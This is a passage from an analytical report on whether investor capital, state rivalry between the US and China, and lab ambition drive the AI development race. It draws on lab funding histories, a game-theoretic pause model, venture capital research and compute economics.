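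Still, some of the evidence is hard to explain as salesmanship. Musk privately told Neuralink colleagues that he feared DeepMind. He had been the largest single donor to OpenAI, whose purpose was to stop one company from controlling AGI, but in 2018 he turned down a chance to stay because he thought it would lose to Google. According to OpenAI, he said he would work on AGI at Tesla instead, and in March 2023 he started a rival lab, xAI.

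### Anthropic's reasons

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other OpenAI employees left around the end of 2020 to start Anthropic, partly because they worried that OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products and too little on safety, according to Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. If that account is right, outside capital helped to create Anthropic before anyone invested in it. OpenAI had turned to commercial products because it needed billions, and this drove away people who became its competitors. They left with experience of building large models, which Microsoft's money had partly paid for.

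*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) divides Anthropic's founding argument into two halves. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful labs are at the frontier, so careful labs should be there. The second is that, once there, they can compete on safety and raise their rivals' standards in a "race to the top". A lab that accepts the first half has to keep up with whoever is fastest, so Anthropic planned to compete from the beginning. Amodei told Kahn that the founders had no idea at first how they would make money.

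Critics dispute what the founders intended. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only second-best models and not push the frontier. Anthropic later described its models, starting with Claude 3 Opus in 2024, as advancing the frontier. If the claim is accurate, Anthropic would seem to have planned to stay close behind its rivals and decided to lead only after taking investors' money. The post doesn't establish that the money caused the change. Rivals' progress could have caused it, or the leaders could have planned to lead all along and let people believe otherwise.

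Money clearly changed what Anthropic's founders could do. The company's first major round, led by Tallinn in May 2021, raised $124 million, nearly as much as OpenAI's non-profit had received from all its donors. A round in early 2025 raised $3.5 billion. Seven researchers without a product could have written safety papers on a small budget, but their plan to influence other labs from the frontier needed more money than any donor is known to have offered.

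Amodei's remarks about spending are a poor guide to what Anthropic did. In December 2025 he called rivals' announcements of new data centres "frothy" and suggested that some companies were trying to borrow too much. Less than a year later, Anthropic listed the $895.4 billion of commitments described in section 1 in its prospectus. He may have changed his mind when revenue grew faster than he expected, but he also had an interest in making his company look disciplined. In June 2026 he told interviewers that whether Anthropic or OpenAI was right would depend partly on "who wins in the market", according to Business Today (2026).

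### Labs with rich parents

Google and Facebook were spending heavily on AI research before investors had put much money into independent labs. By Sutskever's estimate, Google Brain alone had more than 160 times as many GPUs as OpenAI in 2017. Neither company needed investors who believed in AGI, because advertising paid for the research.

Alphabet and Meta now spend more than the independent labs could match from their own revenue. Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2025 was about $91 billion and Meta's was about $72 billion, mostly for data centres and the chips inside them. Alphabet's figure is roughly twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on everything that year. But only part of this spending pays for frontier models, because the same buildings run search, advertising, video and cloud services.

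Their leaders have defended this spending as if they were in a race. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk because superintelligence might arrive before Meta was ready. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't order him to spend more or less.

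These remarks are weaker evidence than they seem that labs would race without outside investors. Both men were defending huge bills to shareholders who might have preferred the cash, and the risk of being late is a better defence than admitting they might be wrong. Zuckerberg was also trying to hire researchers from other labs, who would rather join a company that intends to win. The spending itself is more convincing than the reasons given for it. But it counts as racing under this report's definition only if Alphabet and Meta would have spent less with no rivals, and their most capable rivals include companies funded by outside investors.

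### DeepSeek and the limits of a private fortune

DeepSeek comes closest to a lab funded by its founder alone. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund billionaire, started it in 2023 and for years refused outside investment, according to Fortune (2026). He told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the American ban on exporting advanced chips. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, which excludes earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek divided its budget at all like OpenAI, the full cost of V3 was probably many times higher.

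DeepSeek's behaviour fits the argument from ambition better than any other case. It built models near the frontier with no investor to please, and it published their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that anyone could run them. A lab pursuing a winner-take-all prize would be unlikely to give away its lead this way. So Liang may have been ambitious and fast without racing for a prize, although DeepSeek was still trying to catch up with American labs that had raised billions.

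Liang's own money was eventually not enough. In June 2026 DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, worth about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) confirmed the sum from a regulatory filing by a luggage maker that had invested indirectly. Liang provided 20 billion yuan, the technology company Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and a state investment fund 1 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). The money was mainly for compute, hiring and developing models. Sacra, which researches private companies, cites a Crunchbase report of another round in October worth $15.9 billion, more than twice as much as the first.

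Most of the new investors have no power to pressure DeepSeek. They had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Only the state fund kept voting rights. This is about as clear an example as we are likely to get of money that enables a lab without directing it. The deal also suggests that the founder's wealth limited how long he could keep up without help. Liang had turned investors away when he thought he didn't need them, and changed his mind as the cost of compute rose.

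### Who was answering whom?

Self-funded and investor-funded labs affect each other, so comparing them isn't a fair test of whether labs would race without outside investors. OpenAI's founders started their lab because they feared Google. OpenAI then took Microsoft's money, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT. Two months later DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly warned against moving fast and breaking things. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and Pichai said the merger would significantly accelerate Google's progress in AI.

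That sequence makes it likely that an investor-funded rival sped up a lab that needed no investors, but it doesn't prove it, because Google had other reasons to merge two labs that did similar work and shared computers. Sutskever had heard in 2017 that Google Brain's experiments were using up DeepMind's computing allowance. But if ChatGPT prompted Google to hurry, Google's speed in 2023 was partly an effect of investment in OpenAI, even though Google funded its own work.

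The influence also went the other way. When OpenAI argued in December 2024 that it needed a new structure to raise more money, it pointed to the growing popularity of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude, Fortune reported. Meta had paid for Llama out of its profits, so a self-funded rival helped an investor-funded lab justify raising capital. That capital then increased the competitive pressure on Meta.

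The parent companies' budgets also depend partly on investors' money. Google sells compute to Anthropic, which has paid for part of it with investors' cash, so some of Alphabet's spending on data centres depends on investors' willingness to fund a competitor. If investors stopped funding independent labs, Alphabet would lose both a customer and a rival. Each loss would probably make it spend less, although it might also buy the chips that its rival could no longer afford.

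### A world with less capital

The effect of having less money would have depended on the size and timing of the shortfall. When Musk stopped his regular $5 million donations in August 2017, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations, and OpenAI carried on. In this small-scale case of the replacement test from section 1, losing one funder turned out not to matter. If Brockman's notes are right, OpenAI couldn't have used much more than $150 million in 2018, so doubling its donations might have made little difference that year.

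By the early 2020s, OpenAI needed more money than donors could provide. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Neither sum would have come close to covering OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so without investors the lab would have had to stop working at the frontier or find a company to support it. Musk wanted it inside Tesla, and in March 2018 four or five large corporations were willing to invest to get access to its technology, even with a limit on their returns. Microsoft could easily have funded a $1 billion investment from its own business. Without investors who bet on AGI, OpenAI might therefore still have existed, but as part of a larger company whose managers could close it or assign it other work.

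Anthropic would probably have found this harder. Its founders had left one lab because they disagreed with its commercial direction, and joining another large company would have given them less control over safety. Anthropic is therefore the clearest candidate for a lab that exists because of outside investors, even though its founders were the most worried about racing.

The documents contain almost no evidence about Google. In 2018, Karpathy and Musk expected Google to dominate the field unless it had a rich rival. If they were right, Google would have had no close competitor in a world with little outside capital, and the models in section 2 predict that a lab in that position would face much less pressure to hurry. But Google would still have had to watch Meta, and perhaps a lab at Tesla or Microsoft. Nobody outside Google can say how quickly it would have released a chatbot if OpenAI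 hadn't released one first.

The surviving records are also biased toward founders who raised money. OpenAI's emails became public because the company succeeded, grew valuable and ended up in court with one of its founders. People who wanted to build AGI in 2015 but couldn't raise the money left no comparable archive. If there were many of them, ambition was common and access to capital determined who could act on it, but a history based on the funded labs would make ambition look like the whole explanation.

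## How much of the race is rivalry between the United States and China?

When Altman and Musk planned OpenAI in 2015, they feared Google as a rival. Many leaders of American labs now say they can't slow down because of China. If they are right, the two governments would keep the race going even if nobody were investing in AGI.

### The argument that China would keep going

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that the formula for powerful AI is too simple for anyone to suppress. If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. In an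 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, Amodei called the argument that China will jump ahead if America slows down "absolutely correct".

In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic fears that AI could do the surveillance and repression for which dictatorships have always needed people. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the US tightens its controls on chips, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, which puts more pressure on labs in both countries to release models without careful testing and makes governments hesitate to regulate them. On this account, rivalry between states makes labs move faster and take less care.

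Amodei blames more than rivalry between the two countries. According to Quartz, his essay calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". He has said that he had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me" when he proposed even slight restraint. In June 2026 he told ABC News (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*) that countries and AI labs would all have to agree to a pause, so he expects labs as well as countries to keep one another from pausing.

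### What the governments do

China's government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, according to Anthropic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (nearly $150 billion) of investment. These totals don't show how much money reaches labs that are trying to build AGI. In an April 2025 speech, President Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" and warned of its "unprecedented risks", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

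The American government pays for little of the work on frontier AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The 2024 request equals only 2 percent of Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2025.

The US government has had more effect by holding China back. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies. American officials had at first worried about the misuse of AI in general and then focused on China, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that tighter controls would give the US about 11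 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Yet Anthropic thinks the best American models may be only several months ahead. It attributes this to Chinese labs' talent, smuggled chips, rented data centres in Southeast Asia that American controls don't reach, and distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. If Chinese labs depend on copying American models, an American pause would probably slow them without stopping them, because they would lose part of what they learn from but would still have their own researchers and limited chips.

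Governments also invest in AI. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are funding national AI ambitions, and each wants to lead its region, according to the Middle East Institute. A government that wants its own AI industry may pay more for a stake in a lab than an investor who only wants a return. In that case, rivalry between states partly explains the lab's funding. But the Chinese state fund in DeepSeek's first outside funding round supplied only 2 percent of the total.

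### Whom are American labs racing?

In The Wire China, the researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that China isn't racing to AGI and that the race is "between U.S. companies". They saw no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project, and they report that most influential policy advisers in China didn't think AGI was imminent. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and aims to spread AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI.

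Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's chief executive announced a path to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, with over $53 billion of investment. Zhipu is closer in size to an ordinary startup. It has raised about $2 billion, including its share listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

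The chip controls may be part of the reason for China's caution. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for labs with fewer chips and less capital. If so, China might race harder without the controls. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says Chinese officials already saw AI in the same practical way six years ago, before the controls began.

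Gan's model from section 2 gives a rough idea of how much pressure China puts on an American lab. In the model, each rival puts pressure on a lab to hurry in proportion to that rival's chance of winning. Suppose three American labs are level and one Chinese lab is six months behind. With Gan's value of κ, the Chinese lab accounts for 24 percent of the pressure on any one American lab, and the other two American labs account for the rest. If the Chinese lab is 18 months behind, its share falls to about 11 percent.

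This calculation includes only the commercial prize. An American executive may think that losing to a Chinese lab would be much worse than losing to another American one. If the Chinese lab is six months behind, the executive would have to consider losing to it about three times as bad as losing to an American lab for China to account for half the pressure.

### Who gains from the China argument

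OpenAI was citing competition with China to seek funding long before ChatGPT. In 2017 Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars so that OpenAI could match an "AGI Manhattan Project" that he said was under way in China, Transformer reports, citing the New Yorker. One official later concluded that the China story "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2015 Altman had compared his own plan to get ahead of Google to the Manhattan Project.

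Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and used competition with China to support every proposal.

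An argument can be true even if a company profits from it. But companies that agree about the Chinese threat disagree about what to do, and each prefers a policy that suits its business. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, which would hold back Chinese labs that compete with it. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided". In July 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, denied ever aiming to protect labs like Anthropic from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

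The critics aren't entirely independent either. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article. Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and supported think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's China policy.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate dangers, either of which might encourage labs to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. They also thought the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI.

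Later writers have argued that the story produces the race. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* says that American lobbying about China "creates a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection think the idea of an arms race is powerful more because it can fulfil itself than because it is accurate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, don't think China is clearly racing now, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the story takes hold. They also doubt that the US has consistently raced, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

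The rivalry is supposed to reinforce itself. American officials who believe in a race restrict China's access to chips, China retaliates and builds its own, and its response seems to confirm that there was a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a "snowball effect". Phenomenal World (2025) considers the restrictions at least as likely to have stimulated innovation in China as to have held it back. Anthropic replies that China's big programmes to develop its own chips began years before the restrictions.

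There is little direct evidence that race talk has changed what Chinese labs do. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The remark suggests that race talk may weaken caution, but it doesn't show that any lab sped up.

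### When would both countries choose to pause?

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that each country will race because it expects the other to. To find out when that is true, Roussel and colleagues modeled a game in which two states each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI experts. Pausing lowers a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, it faces no such risk.

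A safe win is worth 1 to a state. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. If either state loses control, both get −C, so at C = 2 the disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The outcome also depends on the gap between the states' capabilities and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

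Let P be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and let s = 0.85 be the chance that a racing winner keeps control. B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much a state gains by racing against a rival that pauses. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if:

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

It will pause even against a racing rival if:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

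The table applies these formulas to four cases. It gives the cost of disaster at which both states are willing to pause.

| Case | Both will pause if the other does | Both will pause whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Level states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Level states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader has a 95% chance, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.9 | 17.8 |

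In the top row, if C is below 1.6, both states race even though both would be better off pausing. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a race are both stable, so the result depends on whether each state trusts the other. Above 8.9, each would pause even without trusting the other. A smaller advantage for the winner and more uncertainty about the technology both make a pause easier.

People disagree about how large W is. Contributors to Lawfare argue that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly learn from and copy one another, which would make W small. Anthropic also sees no finish line, but expects an advantage in compute to compound into a lasting lead.

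The bottom row complicates Anthropic's case for a large lead. A leader with a 95 percent chance of winning will pause at any value of C, even if the other state races. If it pauses alone, it still wins 82 percent of the time, and the chance of losing control is about 3 percent instead of 15. A large lead therefore makes the world safer in the model. But the state that is behind keeps racing until C reaches 3.9, rather than 1.6 if the two were level, so the lead makes a mutual pause harder to reach. Anthropic, however, expects China to be most willing to cooperate on safety when the US is far ahead.

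Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once, can't choose to develop AI more slowly and carefully, and have no internal politics. The last limitation matters most here. A lead over China would let the United States pause if it acted as one player, but it wouldn't give any American lab a lead over its American rivals, so someone would have to make them all stop. A pausing state can still win under the formulas, so "pause" means developing with maximum care, and the model doesn't cover a permanent ban. It also leaves out the problem of checking whether the other side has paused.

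The researchers argue that governments increasingly see C as high. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the national safety institutes that followed. Much of that evidence predates January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety.

### Which came first?

OpenAI's early fundraising doesn't fit the idea that rivalry between states drew capital into AI. Altman invoked China when he asked for government money in 2017, but the company's first billion came from Microsoft. Chinese chipmakers and the Gulf states' AI programmes fit better, because governments paid for them to serve national goals. The American chip controls began a month before ChatGPT came out, so the investment boom that followed ChatGPT can't have caused them.

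Capital has since added to the rivalry. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund in August 2025 that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an influential essay in 2024 urging the US to beat China to AGI. Transformer reports that he then started a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Large private bets could also persuade governments that superintelligence is feasible, which in the moratorium model lowers σ and makes states more likely to race.

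Investors and governments may also have been responding to the same technical progress. Biden's officials became more worried about AGI after ChatGPT. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks used it to defend the repeal of Biden's order. Anthropic called its Mythos Preview model, released to selected partners in April 2026, a "wake-up call" for policy on China. But labs need compute to make progress, and investors paid for much of the progress that alarmed governments, so less capital would probably have meant a milder rivalry too.

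Rivalry with China has affected American labs most clearly by giving them an argument against rules that would slow them all down. The labs still rely on private investors for money. If that money ran out, the US government might fund the labs itself to keep them from falling behind China, but it would have to spend many times what the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024.

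## Does more capital make labs faster, or only more numerous?

American labs depend on private investors, but that doesn't prove more money makes them faster. Extra money might speed up an existing lab's research, or pay for another lab that does similar work. Economists have studied the same question for venture capital, which is money that specialist funds invest in young companies in exchange for shares.

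### What venture capital did for earlier startups

Hellmann and Puri (2000), in *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy*, come closest to measuring speed. They found that high-tech startups in Silicon Valley with venture capital brought a product to market significantly sooner than those without it. The difference was larger among innovators than among firms that imitated existing products. But innovators were also more likely to get venture capital, so investors weren't choosing at random. If they also preferred startups that had nearly finished a product, the firms they backed would still have reached the market sooner even if the money had no effect.

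Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, used a change in pension rules to address this problem of reverse causation. American pension funds had to invest prudently, and until 1979 their managers took this to exclude venture capital. That year the Labor Department decided that a small share of risky investments was acceptable, and venture funds raised much more money. The decision had nothing to do with how many good inventions were waiting for funds, so any rise in patents after it is better evidence that money causes innovation.

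Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, compared 20 manufacturing industries over three decades and found that industries patented significantly more when they received more venture capital. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital equalled less than 3 percent of spending on research and development, but they estimated that it accounted for 8 percent of industrial innovations. By that estimate, a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as many innovations as a dollar of ordinary research spending. Fox (1999), in *Venture Capital Spurs Innovation*, reported that an earlier version of the study put the share at 15 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

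Patents also measure inventions, not economic progress. VoxEU reports that Ueda and Hirukawa used the same statistical model and found that venture capital had no significant effect on total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces. Their later paper, *Venture Capital and Innovation*, tested whether venture capital or innovation came first in American manufacturing. Its productivity results fitted the view that new technology attracts venture capital.

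In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) examined 12,285 American startups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2004 and recorded what had become of them by the end of 2010. The table compares startups first funded in busy quarters, when investors backed more new firms than usual for the period, with those first funded in quiet ones.

| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
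|---|---|---|
| New startups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first round | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in first three years, if the firm went public | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Startups from busy quarters failed far more often, but the successful ones were worth more and patented more. Investors therefore seem to have taken bigger risks, not just made worse choices. The shares in the table imply that a busy quarter produced about 21 companies that went public and 68 that failed, against 12 and 17 for a quiet quarter. Yet successful firms in both groups took almost the same time from first funding to going public.

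A promising but risky new technology could alone explain this pattern, since it would attract investors and also cause many failures. To rule that out, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds, which purchase established companies, had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Pension funds and university endowments tend to invest in buyout and venture funds together, so when buyout funds raise more, venture investors also have more to spend, whatever startups are available. When venture investment rose for this reason, investors still chose riskier and more inventive startups, and the effect was even larger. The method would fail if something else, such as widespread optimism, both increased buyout fundraising and later made startups more adventurous.

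Howell, Nanda and Lerner studied patents from 1976 to 2019 and found that innovation by venture-backed firms fell more in recessions than innovation elsewhere. Early-stage startups' patents were also less original in recessions, and other inventors cited them less often. The researchers think limits on the supply of capital are an important reason.

This is good evidence that more venture capital produces more startups, and more unusual ones. The evidence that it speeds up individual startups is weaker and rests mainly on Hellmann and Puri's comparison. But most of these startups raised a few million dollars at first and might have struggled to spend ten times as much on research. An AI lab can spend almost any sum on compute, so money could affect its pace more directly.

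### The race to sequence the human genome

A new competitor's money can also speed up an organisation that receives none of it. Public laboratories began the Human Genome Project in 1990 to read all 3 billion letters of human DNA and share them freely, and they expected to finish in 2005. By 1998 they had produced only about 10 percent of the sequence, according to Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*.

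In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a private company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome and sell access to its data. The Financial Times' *Rival strategies race to unravel genetic code* (1998) put Perkin-Elmer's commitment at about $200 million. That was two thirds of what the US government spent on the public genome project that year.

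Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, promised another $184 million over seven years. Its laboratory, the Sanger Centre, raised its target from a sixth of the genome to a third. In October the American planners promised a working draft of 90 percent of the genome by 2001 and the complete sequence by 2003, two years earlier than planned. In March 1999 the project's leaders moved the draft's deadline up again, to early 2000. Celera and the public project announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000, and the public project finished the full sequence in April 2003.

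Some of this was already under way before Celera. The Wellcome Trust was considering the Sanger Centre's request for more money when the news about Celera broke, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. In the October plan, officials attributed the acceleration to better technology, experience from pilot projects and the international partners, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Plan Highlights*, but they had a reason to leave out a rival that had embarrassed them. Bob Waterston, who ran one of the main American sequencing centres, attributed the acceleration to both new sequencing machines and Celera's announcement. Perkin-Elmer's instrument business sold those machines, so it supplied both sides of the race.

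John Sulston, the Sanger Centre's director, said that the charity wanted to finish quickly mainly to help medical research. But he acknowledged that the private effort had helped in "raising the temperature", according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*.

The American budget grew no faster after Celera appeared than before. It rose from $303.8 million in 1998 to $315.6 million in 1999 and $360.6 million in 2000, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That was an increase of 19 percent in two years, compared with 25 percent in the previous two. Human sequencing was only a small part of the total, so managers could speed it up by spending the budget differently. In March 1999 they awarded $81.6 million to three American sequencing centres, while the Wellcome Trust planned to give the Sanger Centre $77 million more over the next year.

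Celera probably sped up the draft more than the finished sequence. The 2003 date for the finished sequence was set within five months of Celera's announcement but had other plausible causes, while the second change to the draft's deadline came when the two sides were openly competing. The public project also met its new deadline partly by producing a less complete version first. Private investors funded Celera, and the public project responded mostly with public and charitable money, much as Google responded to ChatGPT with its advertising profits. If investors had refused to fund Celera, the public project would have kept its budget but had less reason to hurry.

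### How labs enter and leave the race

New AI labs have also raised large sums before they had anything to sell. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September, when it had about ten employees. Its backers included the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, according to Adekoya (2025). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. It raised about $2 billion that summer, months before its first product.

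Neither company could have paid for its compute from revenue, so both needed outside capital. It is harder to tell whether the capital also drew the founders away from other labs. Money for AI was plentiful, and Adekoya notes that about 60 percent of Sequoia's new investments in 2023 were in AI, up from 16 percent a year earlier. But Sutskever had helped remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive for a few days in 2023, and might have left even with no prospect of raising $1 billion. Without that money, he would probably have had to join someone else's lab.

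In Gan's model, adding a fourth lab sped up the first three considerably, but that lab was an equal competitor, unlike a new company with $1 billion. A company that sells nothing also takes no customers from its rivals, and it may even slow them a little by hiring their best researchers.

Richer companies tend to absorb labs that run short of money. After leaving DeepMind and Google, Suleyman co-founded Inflection, which raised about $1.5 billion and built a chatbot called Pi that brought in little revenue. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of the staff, and paid Inflection to license its models. Three months later Amazon did much the same with Adept, which had raised more than $400 million to build AI that could operate software. Adept said that if it had kept training its own models, it would have had to devote much of its attention to raising money.

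These exits reduced the number of independent labs without taking the researchers out of the field. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, and David Luan, Adept's chief executive, went on to lead a research lab at Amazon. Both moved to companies that could pay for far more compute. A shortage of capital at a small lab can therefore reduce the number of competitors without reducing the amount of research.

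### How much of a funding round becomes compute

If a lab divided a $1 billion funding round the way Anthropic divided its 2025 budget, about $420 million would go to research compute, $280 million to compute for customers, and $300 million to staff and everything else. If it also split its research compute spending as OpenAI did in 2024, only about $42 million of the $420 million would go to the final training runs of released models.

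In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026, Amodei roughly estimated that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that price, the $420 million would pay for 28 to 42 megawatts for one year. He estimated that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, several hundred times as much. A round of this size funds a serious research programme, but it doesn't keep a lab at the frontier for long. Amodei expects the industry to settle at three or perhaps four leading companies, as cloud computing has, because a newcomer might need $100 billion and would also have to match the incumbents' expertise.

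Chip factories and data centres limit how much compute labs can buy in total. Suppose three labs are the only buyers of 12 units of compute and each spends the same amount, so each gets 4. If investors double every lab's budget before the factories can expand, the price doubles and each lab still gets 4. If they double only one lab's budget, that lab gets 6 units, 50 percent more than before, and the others get 3 each. If research speeds up with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the best-funded lab works about 22 percent faster and the other two about 13 percent slower. Investment can therefore advance the frontier even when chips are scarce, by concentrating them in one lab.

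Higher prices also encourage suppliers to build more. Amodei expects the industry's yearly construction to triple each year, reaching about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. A data centre takes a year or two to build, so a wave of investment at first mostly affects who gets the chips and later increases the total supply.

### Why Anthropic didn't buy more compute

In the interview, Amodei said he had a hunch that AI would match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as it could, since such a system ought to earn trillions of dollars. Amodei replied that $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 "can't be produced", but most of his answer was about the danger of bankruptcy.

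Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous two years and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic would have to order its compute for 2027 well before it knew whether the growth would continue. Amodei said that if the company committed to spending $1 trillion a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it.

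If revenue grew fivefold each year instead, it would reach $250 billion, leaving a gap of $750 billion a year. The $131 billion Anthropic had on hand later in 2026 would have covered the gap for about two months.

Amodei was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure when customers would pay for it. Companies take time to adopt new tools, and a drug that AI discovers still has to be tested in trials and manufactured. He thought trillions in revenue might arrive a year or two after the country of geniuses, but could imagine it taking as long as five. So a lab can be right about AGI and still go bankrupt because it bought its data centres too early.

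Patel objected that an AI lab could put the geniuses to work on its own research, and that buying more compute would matter if a competitor was buying a trillion dollars' worth. Amodei conceded some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Amodei also argued that extra research compute brings diminishing returns. In his example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it for research. Raising the research share to 70 percent costs $20 billion and gives the lab 1.4 times as much research compute. If the lab's compute triples every year, the rate he gives for the industry, it would have reached that level in less than four months anyway. At that rate, doubling its research compute would put it about seven and a half months ahead of schedule. Four months might still be worth $20 billion to a lab that expects the winner to take everything. Amodei doesn't expect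 a monopoly, which makes it easier for him not to spend the money.

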